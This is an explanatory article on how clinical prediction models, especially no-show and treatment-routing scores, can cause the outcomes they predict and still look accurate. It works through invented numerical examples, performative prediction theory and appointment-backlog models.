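# Feedback loops in predictive health routing: when missed appointments and poor outcomes caused by a model are read as proof that it works

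## How a prediction about a patient can return as evidence for itself

Hospitals and clinics use statistical models to predict which patients will miss an appointment, get worse, or gain little from a treatment. Staff then use these predictions for routing, which means any decision about where, when or whether to see, contact or treat someone. A feedback loop arises when the routing helps cause the predicted result and that result then counts as evidence that the model was right. Missed appointments are the clearest example, partly because they are so common. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, puts the average rate at about 23% across four decades of studies worldwide.

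### One patient through the decision chain

Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* describes an imaginary patient with an hourly job who skips a routine physical at 11 a.m. because they need the pay for that month's rent. The office notes the absence in the file. When the patient calls to rebook, the clinic assumes they will miss the new appointment too and books another person into the same slot. This time the patient comes, and has to take three unpaid hours off work instead of two because seeing the doctor takes longer.

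Suppose the clinic now uses a model, which gives this patient a 40% chance of missing the next visit. The scheduler therefore picks another double-booked slot, three weeks later than most patients get. By then the patient's shifts have changed, and the last wait has made the patient less willing to come. The patient stays home, the clinic records a no-show, and the model puts the chance of missing the following appointment at 55%.

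In this decision chain, data produce a score, the score prompts staff to act, their action shapes what the patient experiences, and the clinic records an outcome that goes back into the data. The story is invented, and its most important link is a conjecture. In *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani suggested that long waits in overbooked slots may make patients less engaged and so cause more no-shows, but did not report measuring this effect.

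A no-show is a booked appointment that the patient neither attends nor cancels in time. *Enhancing Health Equity by Predicting Missed Appointments in Health Care* (Yang, Madanian and Parry, 2024) lists its other names as Did Not Show, Did Not Attend and Failed To Attend. Services set different deadlines for cancelling, so a no-show rate is hard to interpret without knowing the deadline.

The early part of the chain is ordinary practice. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori et al., 2025) describes a no-show model used in New York and made by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. The model uses 22 pieces of information about the appointment and the patient's history. It computes a score when someone books the appointment and again every night during the week before it, and schedulers can see the score while they work. According to Flagel, schedulers in different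 departments used the score differently.

### What staff do with a score

Overbooking means booking more patients than a slot can serve because some are expected not to come. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, work through a session with five patients and four half-hour slots between 9 and 11 a.m. They look for the schedule that best limits the combined burden of patients' waiting and the doctor's idle time and overtime. That schedule puts two of the three patients with the highest predicted risk of not attending in the same slot, and the third in the next slot. If both double-booked patients arrive, one of them waits 30 minutes, and the delay carries over to the next patient. Of the two patients with good attendance scores, one never waits, and the other waits only if all three high-risk patients arrive.

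A score can also determine which date a patient gets, and therefore the lead time, which is the number of days between booking and the appointment. Flagel notes that study after study has found more no-shows with longer lead times. A clinic that saves its early dates for patients with good scores therefore gives the others longer lead times, which are associated with missed visits but may not cause them. Software sometimes does part of the scheduling. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design in which a program trained by trial and error uses each patient's no-show probability to guide booking decisions.

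Clinics can also use the same kind of score to help patients attend. HealthLeaders reported that UCSF Health, the University of California San Francisco's hospital system, considered using Epic's model for overbooking but decided to use no-show scores only for outreach, which included reminders, calls and rides to the clinic. In a pilot in 12 departments, no-shows fell by 9% on average. That figure comes from comparing one year with the year before, without a control group, so other changes may account for some of the drop.

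Scores influence referral, treatment and payment as well as appointments. NEJM Journal Watch describes US health systems that run proprietary algorithms over medical records to find high-risk patients, hoping to intervene early. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that doctors can use ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to decide whom to send to a cancer centre. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Manchester score, which doctors use in small cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients whose outlook is poor. An insurer can use a predicted length of stay to decide how many days of care to approve.

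### Labels, features and two kinds of accuracy

Developers build a no-show model from past appointments. Each appointment has a label, which is the recorded outcome the model is meant to predict (attended or missed). It also has features, which are the model's inputs, such as the weekday, the lead time and the number of earlier no-shows. Training finds a rule that connects the features to the labels. Retraining means fitting the model again, or adjusting its predicted rates, on data collected since it came into use.

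A missed visit becomes a label in the next training set and also adds one to the patient's count of earlier no-shows, which is a feature. The patient's score can therefore rise the next day without any retraining.

Suppose a clinic gives five patients scores of 70%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 20%, and the patients at 70% and 40% then miss their visits. Ranking accuracy, usually called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Pairing each of the two patients who missed their visits with each of the three who attended gives six pairs. The patient who missed the visit has the higher score in every pair except the one that compares 40% with 50%. The AUC is therefore five sixths, or 0.83, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91 in the data that Van Calster and colleagues used, while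 Flagel gives 0.646 for the New York no-show model on days without severe weather.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates. If 100 patients each have a score of 20%, about 20 of them should miss their visits. A model can rank patients well and still get these rates badly wrong. In the group of five, the scores average 40%, and two of the five patients, also 40%, missed their visits. Halving every score would not change the order, so the AUC would still be 0.83, but the scores would add up to one expected no-show when there were two.

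Van Calster and colleagues argue that good ranking and good calibration do not show that a model can aid decisions, because neither measure accounts for the harm done by acting on a wrong prediction. Both measures also compare the score with the outcome, which may depend on what staff did about the score.

### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating or just wrong

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) breaks the idea into four elements. Someone treats a prediction as credible, someone acts on it, the situation is sensitive to that action, and the predicted outcome comes about as a result. A self-defeating prediction shares the first three, but the action makes the outcome less likely. Machine-learning researchers call both kinds performative prediction, because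 the model changes the data people later use to judge it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. In the self-fulfilling case, a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In the self-defeating case, a high predicted risk of readmission can lead to follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital.

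A model may also be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to anyone's actions, or accurate because it reflects an existing inequality. Shanklin and colleagues point out that Black patients in the United States have missed more appointments for reasons related to income and other disadvantages, so a model that predicts more no-shows among them can be correct on the data. If a clinic then gives those patients the double-booked slots, they wait longer. That is unfair even if the waiting causes no missed visits, but it is not by itself a feedback loop.

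These four situations are much harder to tell apart in a clinic than in theory. In an invented example, a model predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% chance of missing an appointment.

| Situation | What the clinic does | No-shows if it had done nothing special | No-shows on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling prediction | Gives all 100 worse slots | 25 | 40 |
| Accurate prediction that reflects existing inequality | Gives all 100 worse slots | 40 | 40 |
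| Self-defeating prediction | Phones all 100 | 40 | 25 |
| Inaccurate prediction | Phones all 100, to no effect | 25 | 25 |

Suppose a model predicts 40 no-shows among a group of patients. If the clinic gives those patients worse appointment slots and then counts 40 no-shows, the model looks perfectly calibrated whether the slots caused 15 of them or none, and the clinic cannot tell which. If the clinic phones the patients instead and counts 25 no-shows, it cannot tell whether the calls prevented 15 absences or the prediction was too high from the start.

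### The outcome that nobody records

A patient's record shows what happened after the action staff took, but not what would have happened to that patient if they had acted differently.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented patient, Hans, who is 62 and in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests point to severe brain damage, the doctors and the family agree to stop life support, and Hans dies. The record shows a poor outcome after a poor forecast, whether the forecast was right or Hans would have recovered with more time. Doctors can learn from wrongly forecasting a good outcome, because treatment continues and the patient fails to recover, but they can't learn from wrongly forecasting a poor one. Mertens and colleagues add that this makes even the cases where the forecast was right unreliable as evidence, since nobody can tell which cases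 those are.

King and Mertens imagine a software fault that makes a police department's predictions of crime hotspots random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where the larger patrols record more crime, so the predictions seem to come true. Another captain keeps patrols at their usual strength everywhere, finds no match between prediction and crime, and has a reason to ask what went wrong. Similarly, if worse appointment slots really do cause no-shows, even random scores would appear to have some predictive power in clinics.

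*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, warns that when doctors act on a bad prognosis and the treatment works, the model looks inaccurate. A hospital that judged its models by accuracy alone might then discard one that was saving lives.

To estimate how patients would have fared if staff had not acted on their scores, a clinic needs a comparison group of patients who receive a score but whom staff route without regard to it. If the clinic selects this group at random, the difference in outcomes between it and the other patients measures the effect of acting on the score. Using such a group makes appointment scheduling somewhat less efficient. For patients like Hans, it would mean continuing treatment despite a credible forecast that treatment will only prolong a very poor life, and Mertens and colleagues argue that doctors'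 duties to the patient weigh against doing so.

### Three conditions for a harmful loop

A harmful loop needs three things to be true together:

- The score changes what staff do.
- What staff do makes the predicted bad outcome more likely.
- Someone uses that outcome to judge the model or to retrain it.

A score on a screen may change nothing. A scheduler can ignore it, or have only one free slot to offer.

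It is harder to establish whether the action produces the outcome. A patient usually learns that a slot is double-booked only on arrival, so double-booking can hardly cause a no-show in that same slot. Any effect would have to come from the patient remembering an earlier wait. A late date, however, can cause a patient to miss that same appointment, because it leaves more time for shifts to change or for the patient to forget. Staff expectations can also change the recorded outcome. King and Mertens describe a teacher who expects a pupil to do well and marks the work generously. Similarly, a receptionist who expects an absence might be quicker to log a late arrival as a no-show.

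King and Mertens distinguish a data loop from a trust loop by how the outcome is used. In the data loop, developers retrain the model on outcomes that it helped to cause, which changes its later predictions. The trust loop needs no retraining. A manager sees that 40 of 100 patients missed their appointments, as the model predicted, and extends the booking rule to more clinics. Checking the AUC first may not prevent this. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can harm patients and still rank them as well as it did before.

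## When a harmful model still looks accurate: the theory

Researchers who test medical prediction models check ranking accuracy far more often than calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that several guidelines and reviews accept good test results as enough reason to use a model in routine care. In a 2025 paper in *Patterns*, they prove that a model can get such results and still do harm. Their proof needs only two kinds of patient, one treatment, and a yes-or-no outcome.

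### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Their example concerns people with end-stage cancer who receive palliative radiotherapy, which does not aim to cure them. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer people. A hospital therefore decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are worth bearing for them. Researchers build a model that uses the tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will be alive in six months. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model gives these patients a lower chance of survival, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping and now gives it only to patients who do not benefit.

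Here is the example with invented numbers, for 1,000 patients of each kind:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-tumour patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-tumour patients alive at six months | 700 | 700 |
| Fast-tumour patients alive at six months | 500 | 300 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Under the new policy, 200 more patients die, but the model's AUC rises. The model produces only two scores, so many pairs of patients tie, and each tie counts as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC is then the average of the share of survivors who had the high score and the share of the dead who had the low one. When everyone received radiotherapy, 700 of the 1,200 survivors had slow tumours (58%) and 500 of the 800 patients who died had fast ones (63%), so the AUC was about 0.60. Under the new policy, both shares are 700 out of 1,000, so the AUC is 0.70.

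The model's predictions were accurate for the patients whose records were used to build it. All of those patients had received radiotherapy, so the model estimated their chance of surviving with the treatment. To decide whom to treat, the hospital needed to know how much radiotherapy changed that chance.

### When the AUC holds up

The proof assumes that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, so it treats one of the two groups and not the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after the hospital starts using it as before. They call it harmful if a group of patients does worse under the new policy than under the old one.

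The AUC definition of "self-fulfilling" is unusual. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, like King and Mertens, defines the term by what acting on the prediction causes. Under the AUC definition, a model that changes nothing is self-fulfilling because its AUC stays the same. A model that leads doctors to help patients with a good outlook do even better is also self-fulfilling.

The first result is that the AUC cannot fall if the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely, or at least no less likely, in both groups. If the treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the AUC must fall. For example, suppose the outcome is survival and the treatment works. If a hospital reserves the treatment for patients with good forecasts, its AUC will stay level or rise. Now suppose the outcome is a heart attack and the treatment is a drug that prevents some heart attacks. If a hospital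 starts giving the drug to high-risk patients, its AUC will fall because some of the predicted heart attacks no longer happen. Both findings hold however well the model ranked patients in the old records.

A policy harms a group if it takes away a treatment that was helping them or gives them one that makes them worse. Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so harming that group also makes the average outcome worse.

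Together these results give eight cases:

| Predicted outcome and new rule | Past policy | If the AUC rises, the change was | If the AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | harmful | beneficial |
| Good outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | beneficial | harmful |
| Bad outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | beneficial | harmful |
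| Bad outcome; treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | harmful | beneficial |

A higher AUC means that the gap between the two groups has widened, either because patients with the worse outlook are doing even worse or because those with the better outlook are doing even better. We can tell which happened by comparing the new policy with the old one to see which group's treatment changed. The radiotherapy hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients likely to survive, so its higher AUC is a sign of harm to the patients it no longer treats.

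To test whether this happens only under extreme conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the results for several thousand combinations of settings. They varied the size of the groups, the strength of the treatment, and how much its effect differed between groups. No single effect exceeded an odds ratio of 2.5, which would raise a 50% chance of survival to about 71%. Even when they kept only treatments that help on average, they found harmful policies under which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Some of these involved treatments that worked about equally well in both groups. They used no patient data, so their results don't show how often this happens in real hospitals.

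### What a calibration check adds

The radiotherapy model predicted that 50% of fast-tumour patients would survive, and 30% did. A calibration check would therefore show a gap of 20 percentage points, even though the model appeared to improve when judged by its AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a more general result for models that were calibrated on the old records and now guide a policy that treats the two groups differently. Such a model stays calibrated only if, in each group, the treatment did not change or the change did not affect the outcome.

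A calibration gap does not prove harm, though, because a model that helps patients can also produce one. Another hypothetical hospital has the same kinds of patients, but nobody there used to get radiotherapy, and 700 slow-tumour and 300 fast-tumour patients survived. Its model predicts a 30% risk of death for slow tumours and 70% for fast ones, and the hospital starts treating everyone whose risk is above 60%. Deaths among fast-tumour patients fall from 700 to 500, so 200 more people survive. Yet the model now looks less accurate, because its AUC has dropped from 0.70 to 0.60 and its calibration gap is again 20 points.

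Fewer patients than predicted survived in the hospital that withdrew radiotherapy, and more than predicted survived in the hospital that introduced it. If nothing else has changed, the direction of this gap shows whether the model did harm, because the same comparison defines harm. In practice, sicker patients or a change elsewhere in their care could produce the same gap.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because their theorem considers only the predicted outcome. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital had instead stopped treating the patients with slow-growing tumours. That would have been the best policy available in this example, because nobody would have died as a result and 1,000 people would have avoided the side effects. Neither the AUC nor the calibration would have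 changed.

### What survives in a less tidy hospital

One counterexample shows that a steady AUC does not rule out harm, so that conclusion holds however complicated the hospital is. Good accuracy on old records also guarantees nothing about the effect of acting on the score. The results in the table of eight cases are much less robust. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table only to look back at models that hospitals adopted without proper evaluation, and they leave more varied features and past treatment to later work. The following cases, again with invented numbers, show how the table can be wrong.

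When a model gives more than two distinct scores, the AUC can fall even when a hospital withholds a treatment that works. Suppose 200 patients have a predicted survival of 70%, 1,000 have 50% and 1,000 have 45%, and the hospital stops treating everyone below 60%. The treatment had raised survival by 30 percentage points in the middle group and had no effect in the lowest. Without it, 300 more people die, and the AUC falls from 0.56 to 0.46 because the model still ranks the middle group above the lowest group, which is now more likely to survive.

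Calibration can also miss a change in outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients share a score of 50%, and stopping their treatment causes 100 more deaths among 500 of them and 100 fewer among the other 500. The total number of deaths stays the same, so the model still looks perfectly calibrated.

Past treatment is rarely uniform. Imagine that a hospital used to treat a random half of each group of 1,000 and now gives all 1,000 places to the group with the better outlook. One group gains and the other loses, and the total depends on who benefits more from treatment:

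| Survival without and with treatment, better outlook | Survival without and with treatment, worse outlook | Total survivors before | Total survivors after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% | 30%, 50% | 1,050 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 50%, 70% | 30%, 40% | 950 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The AUC changes by exactly the same amount whether the new policy costs 50 lives or saves 50.

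The mix of patients may also change. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works on performative prediction, distinguish a concept shift, where the link between features and outcomes changes, from a covariate shift, where only the mix of features among the people in the data changes. The proof assumes that only a concept shift occurs. If 900 of the 1,000 fast-tumour patients went elsewhere because the radiotherapy hospital no longer treated them, the model's AUC would be 0.57 instead of 0.70. Because 0.57 is below the original 0.60, anyone relying on the table would conclude that the policy had done good.

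Finally, staff do not always follow a score. If doctors at the radiotherapy hospital ignored it for a random half of the fast-tumour patients, there would be 100 extra deaths instead of 200, and the AUC would rise only to 0.65. If they could recognise the 200 people who would live only with radiotherapy and treated them despite the score, there would be no extra deaths and the AUC would stay at 0.60.

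### Retraining on the model's own effects

So far each hospital has built one model and kept it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the user of a model keeps retraining it. In their framework the data depend on the model, so D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that appears once a model with settings θ is in use. Each round of retraining finds the settings that best fit D(θ), and using those settings produces new data.

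The hospital that withdrew radiotherapy now has records in which 30% of fast-tumour patients survive. A new model trained on these records predicts 70% survival for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones, and the hospital keeps treating the same group of patients. The calibration gap disappears, but the extra deaths continue. This does not contradict the theorem about calibration before and after deployment, because the new model does not fit the old records, in which 50% of fast-tumour patients survived.

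Retraining again would return the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, which means that no other model fits the data it produces any better. A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest error when we test every possible model on the data that it would itself produce. In symbols, where Error(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data D:

- θ is stable if no other model θ′ makes Error(θ′, D(θ)) smaller than Error(θ, D(θ)).
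- θ is optimal if no other model θ′ makes Error(θ′, D(θ′)) smaller than Error(θ, D(θ)).

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, suppose that without predictions, an outcome would happen to 70% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size. Each prediction pushes the true rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50%. A model trained on the old data predicts 70% for the high-rate group, which raises the true rate to 74%. The retrained model predicts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction and the true rate both settle at 75%.

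The optimal model predicts about 83% for this group, although only about 77% will have the outcome. This exaggeration lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183 because it makes the outcomes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. In general, if the true rate would be μ away from 50% without any prediction, and the push has strength ε, the stable prediction is μ/(1 − ε) away from 50% and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε) away.

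*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this second way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to "learning", which means fitting the current data better. It compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while such a model is in use give no reason to doubt it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer can easily check whether a model is stable, using only the data that the current model produces. Checking whether it is optimal is harder, because the developer would have to know what data every other model would produce.

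A stable, perfectly calibrated model does not necessarily benefit patients. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital treats everyone whose predicted survival is above 40%. If its model predicts 50% for patients with fast-growing tumours, they get radiotherapy and 50% survive. If it predicts 30%, they go without and 30% survive. Both models are stable and perfectly calibrated. If an early model mistakenly predicted 38%, these patients would go untreated and 30% would survive. Retraining on those outcomes would lower the prediction to 30%, and further retraining would never undo the error.

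The model with the lowest error here is the one that leads to more deaths. Survival is easier to predict when its chance is 30% than when it is 50%, so the average squared error for these patients is 0.21 instead of 0.25. A developer can avoid this by choosing a different measure of error. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the measure can reward a particular outcome, such as survival, instead of accuracy.

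### When retraining settles down

Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does, and that there is only one stable model to reach, if ε < γ/β. These quantities mean the following:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the data or the settings change.
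- γ is the least amount by which the error curves upwards around its lowest point.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, at most about 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data react only weakly to the model and the error does not change too fast with the data. This result concerns the model's settings and prediction error, not how patients fare.

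Threshold rules violate the condition on sensitivity, because a tiny change in a score can switch a patient's treatment. Perdomo notes that such rules are common, for example in schools where counsellors give extra attention to students below a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes sudden jumps as common in practice and warns that they can quickly make retraining unstable.

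This would happen in the hospital that introduced radiotherapy for patients with a predicted risk of death above 60%. Its first model predicts a 70% risk for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they get radiotherapy and 50% die. The retrained model predicts a 50% risk, so the hospital stops treating them and 70% die. The next model predicts a 70% risk again, and the hospital resumes treatment. Whether a patient gets radiotherapy depends on which version of the model the hospital is using.

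An argument from 1954 explains why the jump matters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, to Herbert Simon. On a square graph with the predicted rate along the bottom and the resulting rate up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. For the fast-tumour patients, the line drops from 70% to 50% when the prediction passes 60%, so it jumps over the diagonal and no single prediction can come true.

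Perdomo proved that a developer can get around this by randomizing the predictions. The hospital could give a random half of the fast-tumour patients a risk of 60% and the other half a risk of 60.1%. Only those at 60.1% get radiotherapy, so chance decides who is treated. Of the untreated patients, 70% die, compared with 50% of the treated patients. Overall 60% die, so the predictions pass any calibration check that groups nearly equal scores together.

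Perdomo's own example shows how badly such a model can predict. An event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Forecasts that switch at random between 50% and just above 50% are virtually calibrated, but their average squared error is 0.25, which is no better than guessing and the worst any forecast can do here. A forecast of 0% would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

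### Forecasts for each possible action

In all these hospitals, a single number has to describe a patient's chances both with and without treatment. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study models that instead forecast the outcome under each possible action. For a fast-tumour patient, the forecast would be 50% survival with radiotherapy and 30% without, and for a slow-tumour patient it would be 70% either way. A doctor could then see which patients radiotherapy would help.

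These numbers stay correct whatever the hospital does with them, as long as the forecast affects patients only through the choice of treatment and nothing else influences both that choice and survival. Boeken and colleagues proved that if we know only which things influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the action (here, the treatment) blocks every other route from forecast to outcome. If a doctor sees "30% without radiotherapy" and also visits the patient less often as a result, the forecast affects the patient by another route and again depends on its own effects.

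Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest a similar fix for banks, which could predict the risk of default at each interest rate. They warn that this would not help if customers changed their finances to suit the model. Patients might also adapt to a model. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms to get the follow-up care that a hospital reserves for high-risk cases.

A correct conditional forecast can score worse than a false one on ordinary accuracy measures. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, put here in medical terms, drug A cures 50% of patients and drug B cures 25%. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the doctor chooses drug A, and the average squared error is 0.25. A dishonest forecaster claims that drug A cures only 20%. The doctor then chooses drug B, so the false claim about drug A is never tested. A quarter of the patients recover,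 as forecast, and the error is only 0.19.

Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to score forecasters mainly on patients' outcomes after the doctor follows their advice, with an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse treatment worth recommending. The other is to estimate how much of the error comes from unavoidable chance and score only the rest. They also show that training a conditional model on this second measure makes it stable and optimal, provided its forecasts affect patients only through the treatment.

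Finding the data is harder. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that models of this kind need either large randomised trials with detailed patient information, or ordinary records in which researchers have measured everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. The radiotherapy hospital had treated everyone, so its records contained no untreated fast-tumour patients from whom to learn the 30% figure. A trial that randomly left some of these patients untreated would have supplied it. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that the untreated group in such a trial also allows a fair test of a model's predictions, because the treatment has not altered those patients' outcomes.

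## How a scheduling rule can create the no-shows it predicts: models and simulations

In a model that predicts missed appointments, the slot a patient gets has the same role as radiotherapy in the hospital examples. A patient given a later date waits more days for the visit, and one given a double-booked slot may wait longer in the waiting room. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run services, have modelled both kinds of waiting.

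### How a backlog feeds itself

Green and Savin (2008), in *Reducing Delays for Medical Appointments*, modelled how large a doctor's panel (a fixed list of patients) can get before most patients can no longer have an appointment on the day they call. Their no-shows include patients who cancel too late for the clinic to refill the slot.

Their model works as follows:

1. Patients call at random times and take the next free slot, so the backlog determines how long they wait.
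2. The longer the backlog, the more likely a patient is to miss the appointment.
3. A missed appointment still uses up a slot, and the doctor sits idle.
4. Some of the patients who missed their appointments book again and join the end of the queue, which lengthens the backlog for the next caller.

For the second step they use this formula:

no-show rate = max − (max − min) × e^(−days/C)

Here min is the rate for same-day appointments, max is the level at which the rate flattens out, and C sets how slowly it gets there. After C days the rate has covered about 63% of the distance from min to max. Green and Savin fitted the formula to data from an MRI facility at Columbia University and to an earlier study of a mental health clinic in Baltimore:

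| | C | min | max | Rate at 7 days | Rate at 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI facility | 50 days | 0.01 | 0.31 | 4.9% | 18.8% |
| Mental health clinic | 9 days | 0.15 | 0.51 | 34.5% | 50.8% |

The fitted curves are rough. For the MRI facility, Green and Savin also quote raw rates of 4% for same-day appointments, 11% at 15 days, 17% at 30 days, 29% at 45 days and 37% at 60 days or more. The fitted curve gives 1%, 9%, 15%, 19% and 22% for the same delays. The raw rates include cancellations as well as no-shows, which may explain the gap. The mental health curve is fitted to only four data points, and a formula with three adjustable numbers can pass close to almost any four points that rise and then level off.

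In Green and Savin's main example, the doctor has 20 slots a day, the no-show rate follows the MRI curve, and everyone who misses an appointment books again. Each patient asks for an appointment about once every 125 days, so a panel of 2,400 patients makes 19.2 new requests a day. By a rough calculation, the doctor can keep up only if at most 4% of appointments are missed, which on the MRI curve corresponds to a backlog of about five days. If a busy fortnight pushes the backlog to ten days, 6.4% of patients miss their appointments and the doctor sees only 18.7 a day, fewer than the 19.2 new requests, so the backlog and the no-show rate keep growing.

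Green and Savin call this a positive feedback effect. In their model, the average backlog climbs steeply once the panel passes about 2,375 patients. When the average backlog exceeds about a day and a half, the doctor also spends less time seeing patients and more time idle, even as patients wait longer. The doctor can offer three quarters of callers a same-day appointment only if the panel has at most about 2,360 patients on the MRI curve, or about 1,810 on the mental health curve. Both limits are below the 2,500 that advocates of same-day scheduling had suggested.

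The effect depends on patients rebooking after they miss an appointment. If none did, the backlog would be the same as if everyone had come, because a missed visit uses up a slot just as a kept one does.

Green and Savin checked their equations against a more realistic simulation in which some patients preferred a later date. The two methods' panel sizes for same-day access usually agreed to within about 3%. This supports using the equations as a shortcut, but it does not show that waiting causes no-shows, because both use the same assumed no-show curves.

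### A worthless score that comes true

In Green and Savin's model, patients have no risk scores and all share one queue. If a clinic uses risk scores to decide who waits longest, the effect can fall more heavily on those patients.

Suppose a clinic has 2,000 identical patients and a score that predicts no-shows no better than a coin toss. It books the 1,000 patients with low scores 7 days ahead and the 1,000 with high scores 45 days ahead. We assume that the MRI curve is causal, so that moving a patient from a 7-day to a 45-day slot raises that patient's chance of missing it, although Green and Savin's data show only that longer waits and no-shows are correlated.

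Under that assumption, 49 patients with low scores (4.9%) and 188 with high scores (18.8%) miss their appointments. The score had an AUC of 0.50 before anyone acted on it. Its AUC is now 0.67, because 188 of the 237 no-shows (79%) had high scores and 951 of the 1,763 patients who came (54%) had low ones. If the score had assigned risks of 5% and 19% to the two groups, it would look well calibrated too. The New York no-show model that Flagel describes has an AUC of 0.646. That AUC may well reflect real differences between patients, but a score with no information about patients could reach the same level through routing alone.

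The clinic's overall no-show rate would not reveal the problem, because the score only determined which patients missed their appointments. The patients are identical, so 237 would still have missed their appointments if staff had assigned the same slots by lottery.

The AUC rises less if longer lead times cause only part of the increase in no-shows. People who book six weeks ahead may have milder complaints, and Green and Savin note that some patients stay away because they no longer need the visit. If lead time caused only half of the 14-point difference, about 119 of the high-score patients would miss their appointments instead of 188, and the AUC would be 0.61. Clinic records offer some evidence of how much of the difference lead time causes.

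Real patients also differ from one another, and then an accurate score can do more damage than a worthless one. Suppose that 1,000 patients follow the MRI curve, another 1,000 follow the mental health curve, and a score tells the two groups apart perfectly. The clinic has 1,000 same-day slots and 1,000 slots a week away:

| Who gets the same-day slots | No-shows, MRI-curve patients | No-shows, mental-health-curve patients | Total | AUC of the score |
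|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with low predicted risk | 10 | 345 | 355 | 0.79 |
| Patients with high predicted risk | 49 | 150 | 199 | 0.64 |

Giving the reliable patients the early dates produces 156 more no-shows, and it makes the score look better. A week's wait barely raises the reliable patients' no-show rate but raises the other patients' rate sharply. Under the formula, an extra day of waiting adds (max − min)/C × e^(−days/C) to the rate. The first day adds about 0.6 percentage points on the MRI curve and 4 points on the mental health curve.

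This sensitivity is easy to overlook because a no-show score gives only a patient's overall risk. In *Panel Size and Overbooking Decisions for Appointment-Based Services under Patient No-Shows*, Liu and Ziya (2014) used queueing models to work out how many patients a service should accept and how far it should overbook. They found that the best choice depends on both how likely patients are to come and how they react to each additional delay.

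### Predictive overbooking, step by step

A clinic can use the same scores to double-book patients without changing anyone's appointment date. The usual method, predictive overbooking, combines a model that predicts attendance with a program that builds the schedule.

First, developers fit the model to past appointments. For example, Lenzi, Ben and Stein (2019), in *Development and validation of a patient no-show predictive model*, used 40,740 appointments from public primary care in southern Brazil, of which patients had missed 13%. They built their models on a random half of the data and tested them on the other half. Next, the model estimates how likely each patient who wants a place in a session is to attend. The scheduling program then compares possible schedules by a weighted sum of waiting, idle time and overtime, and staff book patients into the schedule with the lowest total.

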